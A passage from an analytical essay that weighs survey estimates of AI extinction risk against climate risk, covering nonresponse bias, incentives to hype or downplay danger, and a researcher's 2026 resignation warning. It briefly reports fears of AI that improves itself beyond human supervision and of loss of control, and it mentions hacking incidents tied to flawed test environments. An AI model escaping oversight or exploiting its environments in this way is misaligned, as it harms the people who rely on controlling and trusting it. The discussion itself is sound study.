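Grace found the same 5 percent median among respondents who had given the subject little thought. This is also part of the defence, because such people are unlikely to have taken part out of concern about AI risk.

People could look at the opening pages of the 2023 survey before deciding whether to take part, and 492 opened it and left without answering anything. Of those who responded, 58 percent gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. If all 492 had answered and given a lower chance, that share would have been 49 percent and the median would have fallen below 5 percent. This is an extreme assumption, because people could see only three pages before they had to answer, and extinction first came up on the third. AI Impacts thinks many of those who left had probably done so before reaching that page.

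Some researchers refuse on principle, as Thomas Dietterich did. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people a link to explain why they did not want to take part. Only 12 used it, and two of them mentioned consequences they wanted to prevent, such as support for slowing AI down. From these few answers, AI Impacts considers the possibility that 10 percent of non-respondents stay away because of their opinions, though it thinks the true share is lower. If half of respondents put the risk at 5 percent or more, all of these objectors would put it lower, and the other non-respondents think like the respondents, then the share at 5 percent or more would fall only from 50 to about 46 percent.

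Grace and colleagues also looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents from the 2023 survey. People who worked in industry were 61 percent as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66 percent as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely to answer as the average, and people in Asia were 84 percent as likely. Respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia gave higher estimates of extinction or disempowerment, so a survey that reached more of them might have produced higher estimates overall. But even if respondents and non-respondents matched on such traits, their opinions could still differ. Two professors of the same age in the same department may disagree completely about AI, and this comparison would not detect the bias if only the worried one answered.

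According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks its survey in 2024 probably also under-represented researchers at the companies that build the most advanced systems, because these companies now publish less at the venues from which it takes names. These researchers know the most about those systems, and it is unclear whether including more of them would raise or lower the median. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, told Palisade the chance of extinction was about one in two. But Palisade acknowledges that it found its interviewees through its own contacts and that safety team members are over-represented, so its interviews are poor evidence of what typical staff think.

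### What the response rates allow

One can calculate how far off a survey could be without assuming anything about the people who did not answer. Suppose 15 percent of those invited respond, and half of the respondents give extinction or disempowerment a chance of at least 5 percent. That half makes up 7.5 percent of everyone invited. Anywhere from none to all of the remaining 85 percent might also give a chance that high, so the true share could be anywhere from 7.5 to 92.5 percent.

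The next table applies the same calculation to several surveys. Its last column shows what share of everyone invited could hold a view that half of the respondents hold.

| Survey | Invited | Answered | Response rate | Possible share of all invited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2023 | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% | 7.5–92.5% |
| ESPAI 2024 | 19,874 | 2,052 | 10% | 5–95% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | – | Over 4,000 | 4% | 2–98% |
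| Field | 1,090 | 111 | 10% | 5–95% |
| Nature, IPCC authors | 233 | 92 | 39% | 20–80% |
| The Guardian, IPCC authors | 843 | 383 | 45% | 23–77% |

A large sample doesn't narrow these bounds. O'Donovan and colleagues had more than ten times as many respondents as the Guardian, but their bounds are much wider because a smaller share of the people they contacted responded. ESPAI's response rates are ordinary for a large survey. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26 percent. Based on that analysis, a survey sent to more than 20,000 people would be expected to have a response rate of about 10 percent.

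Response rates in the climate surveys were two to four times as high as in ESPAI, but still low enough for nonresponse to skew the results substantially. The Guardian found that 77 percent of respondents expected at least 2.5 °C of warming. Among everyone it contacted, the share could be anywhere from 35 to 90 percent, depending on the views of those who did not reply. Gizmodo made the same point about Nature's survey, joking that the 141 authors who did not reply might be "happy-go-lucky scientists" too confident of success to bother. The climate surveys also could not hide their subject, as ESPAI tried to do, because an IPCC author who hears from a journalist can guess it.

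On extinction, ESPAI's response problem is milder than the one in climate science. Without a survey of climate scientists on the question, an outsider hears only from those who chose to comment or whom a reporter called. With no list of people invited, there is no response rate from which to calculate a limit on how much the missing views could matter.

Only assumptions about non-respondents can narrow the range. If non-respondents to ESPAI were half as likely as respondents to give an estimate of at least 5 percent, the true share would be about 29 percent instead of 50. The median would then be below 5 percent, but not necessarily by much.

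For ranking AI against climate change, it is more useful to ask how much non-respondents would have to differ from respondents for the median to fall to 1 percent. In 2023 about three quarters of respondents to the general version of the extinction question gave more than roughly 1 percent. The median for everyone invited would fall to that level only if fewer than about 46 percent of non-respondents gave more than 1 percent. A gap of nearly 30 percentage points between respondents and non-respondents is possible but hard to explain, because the invitation revealed so little. Non-response alone is therefore unlikely to have raised the typical estimate from well under 1 percent to the published 5 percent.

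### An audience that chose itself

People at the Harvard event did know the subject in advance, because its title came from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. Before Soares spoke, their average estimate of the risk was 50.5 percent, about three times the mean that AI researchers gave in 2023.

Differences in wording and date explain some of this gap. A second question allows a cleaner comparison, because Soares and Kestin copied its wording from the one-sentence 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Before the talk, 93 percent of the audience agreed with the statement, compared with 70 percent of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Few people at the talk were undergraduates, and AI had advanced since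 the earlier polls, but these differences are unlikely to explain most of the 53-point gap between the audience and the undergraduates. If the ESPAI invitation had asked researchers to help assess the risk of extinction, the survey might also have attracted a disproportionate number of people who were already concerned about it.

The event also exposes a weakness in AI Impacts' defence. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* found that, before the talk, people who knew little about the subject gave about the same estimates as people who knew a lot. Looking only at the less familiar attendees would therefore have revealed no sign of self-selection, even though almost everyone had chosen to come to a talk about extinction. This makes the 5 percent median among ESPAI respondents who had barely thought about the subject weaker evidence against self-selection than it seems.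 The vague invitation is a stronger defence, because people can't choose to take part based on a subject they don't know about. But it protects the survey less with each round, as more researchers remember the last one or have read about its results.

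## Incentives to overstate or understate the danger

Even a survey that everyone answered could mislead if people gain something by giving a high or low figure. Critics of both fields have pointed to rewards for sounding alarmed and for sounding calm. People don't always follow their incentives, so it helps to compare the effect we would expect from each incentive with the evidence.

### Why climate scientists might play the danger down

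The climatologist James Hansen, then at NASA, once told a court that the sea was likely to rise by more than a metre this century if emissions kept growing. A lawyer for the car industry challenged him to name one glaciologist who agreed in public. He couldn't, although conversations and emails had convinced him that many were deeply worried. In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise*, Hansen (2007) attributes their public silence to a professional caution that serves research well but can keep the public from learning of a serious danger.

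James Hansen suspects that funding pressures make climate scientists more reticent about the dangers of warming. In 1978 John Mercer warned that warming could break up the West Antarctic ice sheet and raise the sea by several metres. Hansen noticed that the scientists who called Mercer alarmist were treated as more authoritative, and he thought that those who played down the danger were better at winning grants. After Hansen published a paper in 1981 on the likely effects of fossil fuels, the US Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund his group and publicly criticised the paper. He concedes that these impressions are subjective and that he could not prove the reticence exists.

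Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, call scientists' tendency to understate danger "erring on the side of least drama". They argue that scientists value restraint, and so demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one. Opponents of climate policy have also attacked Stephen Schneider, Benjamin Santer, Michael Mann and others, and other scientists may soften their findings for fear of the same treatment.

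Estimates could also end up too low even if scientists aren't timid. Freudenburg and Muselli (2010), in *Global warming estimates, media expectations, and the asymmetry of scientific challenge*, argue that critics check alarming findings harder than reassuring ones. Critics would then catch most errors that exaggerate the danger and miss many that understate it. In the newspaper reports they examined, new findings were more than twenty times as likely to be worse than the consensus estimate as to be better. This fits their argument, though newspapers may also prefer bad news.

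Governments have some influence too, because their delegates approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line. A country that sells oil can hold out for softer wording, but a low-lying island state can push for stronger wording. The delegates don't rewrite the underlying chapters. Hansen himself thinks the IPCC probably has to be this careful, since its caution is part of why so many countries accept its conclusions.

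### How past climate projections turned out

If climate scientists tend to understate the danger, their projections should turn out too mild more often than too severe. Brysse and colleagues collected several comparisons of IPCC projections with later observations.

| Projection | What happened | Projection was |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, first IPCC report | Less warming than projected | Too high |
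| Temperature, next three reports | Broadly as projected | About right |
| Sea level, first report | Rose less than the median projection | Too high |
| Sea level, third report: under 2 mm a year | Rose 3.3 mm a year from 1993 to 2006 | Too low |
| Arctic summer sea ice, fourth report | Fell below the worst case in 2007 | Too low |

Except in the first report, the errors in these comparisons understated the danger. Brysse and colleagues also note that IPCC projections had left out the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost could release, although permafrost holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere. They found no clear bias on hurricanes, because the IPCC's claims were close to those of a later group of experts with a wide range of views.

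The pattern is suggestive, but it comes from a few comparisons over short periods, some of which use overlapping data. Brysse and colleagues admit other possible explanations. For example, forecasts may lag behind a system whose changes are speeding up, even if the forecasters are unbiased.

Sea level projections show how hard it is to say who was right. In 2007 the IPCC projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres this century, but excluded rapid changes in ice flow because it could not evaluate them. Hansen complained that the public took these numbers as a full forecast. By 2021 the IPCC's likely range for its highest emissions scenario was 63 to 101 centimetres, which supports his complaint. But Hansen also calculated that the sea would rise by about 5 metres if the contribution from ice sheets doubled every decade, and called this a far better guide than assuming a steady rate. The IPCC's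 newer range is much closer to its old one than to his 5 metres.

Climate scientists were most accurate on temperature, where they have a well-tested theory, and least accurate on ice, where their models were poor. No theory covers human extinction, so caution could distort their judgements about it more than it distorts their temperature projections. This is a reason to suspect that they understate the risk of extinction, but nobody can check that suspicion against an outcome.

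### Whether climate science rewards alarm

Sceptics of climate change have long accused climate scientists of exaggerating to win grants and media attention. They often quote Schneider's remark that scientists "have to offer up scary scenarios" and make little mention of their doubts. In the full passage, he described a conflict between being effective and being honest, and hoped that scientists would be both. The remark is evidence that scientists feel tempted to exaggerate, but not that they do so in their research. According to Brysse and colleagues, the climatologist James Risbey compared words such as "catastrophic" and "irreversible" in writing about climate change with the findings they described, and judged the words reasonable.

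Grant money gives an individual climate scientist little incentive to exaggerate the danger, even if alarm brings more money to climate research as a whole, which Hansen allows is possible. A scientist who makes a reckless claim gets only a tiny share of that money but takes all of the damage to her reputation. Media attention is a more plausible incentive, because it goes to the person who makes the claim.

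Hardly any climate scientists have announced high probabilities of human extinction, though doing so would attract more attention than any figure about sea level. So any rewards for alarm in climate science don't seem to extend to claims about extinction.

A newer criticism, made in Asterisk's *Merchants of Certainty*, is that the climate movement has turned a science of uncertainty into a campaign against doubt. Such a campaign would not necessarily raise estimates of extinction risk. People who want the science to sound settled may avoid discussing extreme outcomes, which are its most uncertain part.

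### Why people in AI might talk the danger up

Critics offer three motives for exaggerating the danger from AI: to advertise the product, to bring in rules that keep out competitors, and to attract money from philanthropists.

In his Zeteo essay *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, the tech critic Paris Marx accuses the industry of overstating the danger to "fill its pockets", as the full title puts it. Warning that AI could end the world can also promote it, because the warning implies that the technology is powerful. Others in the industry have made similar complaints about Anthropic. According to Business Today's *‘Dario is wrong, knows absolutely nothing...’*, a leaked memo attributed to OpenAI's chief revenue officer described Anthropic's message as "built on fear". Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,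 thinks AI is so scary that only Anthropic should build it. Both critics also have business interests at stake, since OpenAI competes with Anthropic and Nvidia profits when more companies build AI.

Other sceptics think the warnings are terrible advertising. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, told Fortune they were "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine" (Forlini 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* argues that the warnings encourage politicians to call for pauses just when the companies are preparing to go public and need fast growth to justify their valuations.

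The second motive is harder to dismiss. The Los Angeles Times reports that cynics suspect the biggest companies of wanting rules that make it harder for new competitors to emerge. According to *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* (De Agostini, 2026), LeCun worries about this more than about extinction. Reuters, as quoted in TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'*, says that the largest AI companies want less regulation or want to shape the rules as governments write them. Wanting less regulation counts against the suspicion, but wanting to shape the rules is compatible with it. The specific rules the companies ask for would be better evidence, because a licence that costs millions of dollars would hurt small firms most, whereas a ban on improving the most advanced systems would hurt the leaders.

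Critics of ESPAI have raised the third motive. Scientific American reports that AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds. Both have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity. Katja Grace replies in the AI Impacts FAQ that money for such surveys has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone. That answer is incomplete, since the money may be easy to find because funders like the results. Her second point is better. Much of the money goes to respondents to reduce non-response bias, and it would be odd to spend $100,000 reducing a bias she wanted.

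Funders could still influence which questions AI Impacts asks, and several critics think the questions lean towards alarm. But the respondents as a group don't work for these funders, and they receive the same payment whether they answer 0 or 100 percent. Philanthropic money more plausibly influences people who work full time on AI safety, because their jobs often depend on it.

### Why people in AI might play the danger down

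Employees of AI companies have obvious reasons to play down the danger. They earn high salaries, many own shares that could lose value if governments restricted the technology, and they don't want to embarrass colleagues they like. Hinton left Google in 2023 to talk more freely about the dangers, according to Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI's exit documents allowed it to cancel the shares of former employees who would not promise to avoid criticising it. OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's shares for this reason, and it dropped the terms.

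People under strong pressure to understate the danger should sound more worried in private than in public, while people exaggerating it as marketing should sound less worried in private. The researcher Jacob Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, says that executives and senior researchers choose their words "to sound sensible" in the press but express fear privately (NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'*). This is one man's account, but evidence of this kind could distinguish between the two explanations.

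TechCentral.ie quotes Samuel Marks, who works at Anthropic, as saying that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. Senior staff usually own more shares, so if owning shares discouraged people from voicing concern, we would expect them to sound calmer. They may be more concerned because they know more, or because the most worried people joined Anthropic early. Nobody has published figures to test his impression.

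### The warnings of September 2026

In early September 2026 Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people who build AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing to build AI that improves itself and of gambling with people's lives. He later told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction, because they aren't intelligent enough to outsmart people to that degree (International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*). He fears a future system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it.

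Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was right and put the risk at more than 10 percent within a decade. He too thought the risk from present models was low, but he said that Anthropic had no plan yet for making a superintelligent system safe and was not clearly on track to have one. Hinton made his comment that this was "not unreasonable" on the BBC's Newsnight on 9 September. Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential early paper on AI safety with Amodei and others, said he saw a "meaningful risk" of catastrophically and irreversibly losing control of AI in the very near term (Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). His claim is broader than Hubinger's because it isn't only about extinction.

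The sceptics had different objections. LeCun said he was not worried "at all" about extinction. He blamed the summer's hacking incidents on badly designed test environments and thought many people in AI safety have an agenda. The linguist Emily Bender complained that the news treats people inside the industry as the experts and ignores its critics. Jack Stilgoe of University College London argued that rules built around an imagined future distract from the companies' present power. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI companies, thought Coxon exaggerated what AI would do soon but found his account of the two companies plausible and disconcerting (Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*).

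LeCun also has a financial stake. His new company, AMI Labs, develops models of the physical world, which he expects to displace the language models that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. If a financial interest were enough to discount a warning, it would also discount his reassurance.

### What a costly statement shows

Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received his first shares, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. He said, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation." He still owns OpenAI shares, but they would probably lose value if governments acted on his warning.

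People rarely give up money to say something they don't believe, so his resignation is good evidence that he is sincere. Suppose an outsider initially thinks he is equally likely to be sincere or to be only seeking attention. If one in ten sincere people would quit at that point, but only one in a hundred attention seekers would, the outsider should now be about 91 percent sure that he is sincere. Big Technology points out that whistleblowers can gain podcast appearances, book deals and jobs at campaign groups, which would make attention seekers more willing to quit and his resignation weaker evidence of sincerity.

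She can infer much less from Coxon's sincerity about whether he is right. Suppose she thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the danger is serious, and that 30 percent of laboratory researchers would come to believe in it if it is, while 20 percent would even if it isn't, because of mistakes or the influence of colleagues. Learning for certain that one randomly chosen researcher believes in the danger should then raise her estimate only to about 27 percent. Coxon's case should raise it even less, because he was not randomly chosen. Among thousands of employees, at least one would probably resign in alarm even if the alarm were unjustified.

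Hubinger's statement is harder to classify because he still works at Anthropic. It could hurt his own interests by leading to a pause in development, or help his employer by strengthening Anthropic's reputation as the careful company. Either way, readers have to judge his figure by his reasons for it.

### Comparing people with different stakes

Comparing groups with different incentives is a better way to look for their effect. People in industry usually have more money at stake in AI than academics do. Industry respondents to the ESPAI should therefore give higher figures than academics if they are answering to advertise, and lower figures if they are answering to protect their shares. AI Impacts found that both groups had medians of at least 5 percent in 2023.

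Academics, who have little to sell, also give the figure that critics attribute to marketing, which is the best evidence against the idea that commercial hype produced the ESPAI result. The test is rough, though, because AI Impacts' FAQ doesn't give separate medians for academia and industry, so one could be 5 percent and the other 10. "Industry" also includes many people who work far from the leading laboratories, and opposite pressures within a group could cancel out.

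For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. They asked about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design better AI systems, faster each time, until the process no longer needs people. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies, who mostly saw a clear path towards automated research.

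Interviewees described pressures both to overstate and to understate the danger. Some sceptics said that companies have reason to exaggerate what their systems can do because they depend on investors. A PhD student said that academics who discuss the danger risk looking like crackpots, and a company researcher thought academics feared losing funding. A professor said that academic culture rewards criticism. Company staff, by contrast, said their leaders encouraged them to discuss the danger.

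Incentives could therefore explain the gap, but so could experience. One former company researcher said that people inside the laboratories had seen earlier predictions of failure turn out to be false. Some company staff also said that academics who strongly believe in rapid progress often leave to join the laboratories. The interviews can't be used to separate these explanations. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, did not choose them at random, and found ten of the 25 interviewees through recommendations and professional contacts. They also asked about the speed of progress, not the chance of extinction, and a person can expect an intelligence explosion and still think people will survive it.

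### Why the direction of a bias is not enough

Someone who knows that an estimate is too low may still not know how much to raise it. Sea level rose 50 to 80 percent faster than the IPCC had projected, while several of its temperature projections were about right. Errors that differ this much within one field are no guide to the size of the error on extinction. Raising Toby Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 for climate change by 80 percent would still leave it below 2 in 1,000. A much larger correction might be right, but there is no record from which to calculate it.

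A related mistake is to correct for bias in only one field. The next table starts from the ESPAI median of 5 percent for AI and Ord's 0.1 percent for climate change, and uses an invented factor of five for any bias.

| Assumption | AI | Climate change | AI is higher by |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias in either field | 5% | 0.1% | 50 times |
| AI overstated | 1% | 0.1% | 10 times |
| Climate change understated | 5% | 0.5% | 10 times |
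| AI overstated, climate change understated | 1% | 0.5% | 2 times |
| Both understated | 25% | 0.5% | 50 times |
| AI understated, climate change overstated | 25% | 0.02% | 1,250 times |

A reader who has heard about hype in AI and reticence in climate science will choose the fourth row, while one who has heard about silenced employees and alarmist climatologists will choose the last. Each has picked one plausible incentive from each field, yet their answers differ by a factor of 625. Climate change would rank first only if the two corrections multiplied to more than 50, for instance if AI researchers overstated the risk from AI eightfold and the climate figure was eight times too low.

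Correcting for incentives is also not straightforward for climate change, because the pressures on climate scientists affect Ord's estimate only through the research he relied on. Superforecasters have less at stake in either field, so their estimates should need less correction for incentives.
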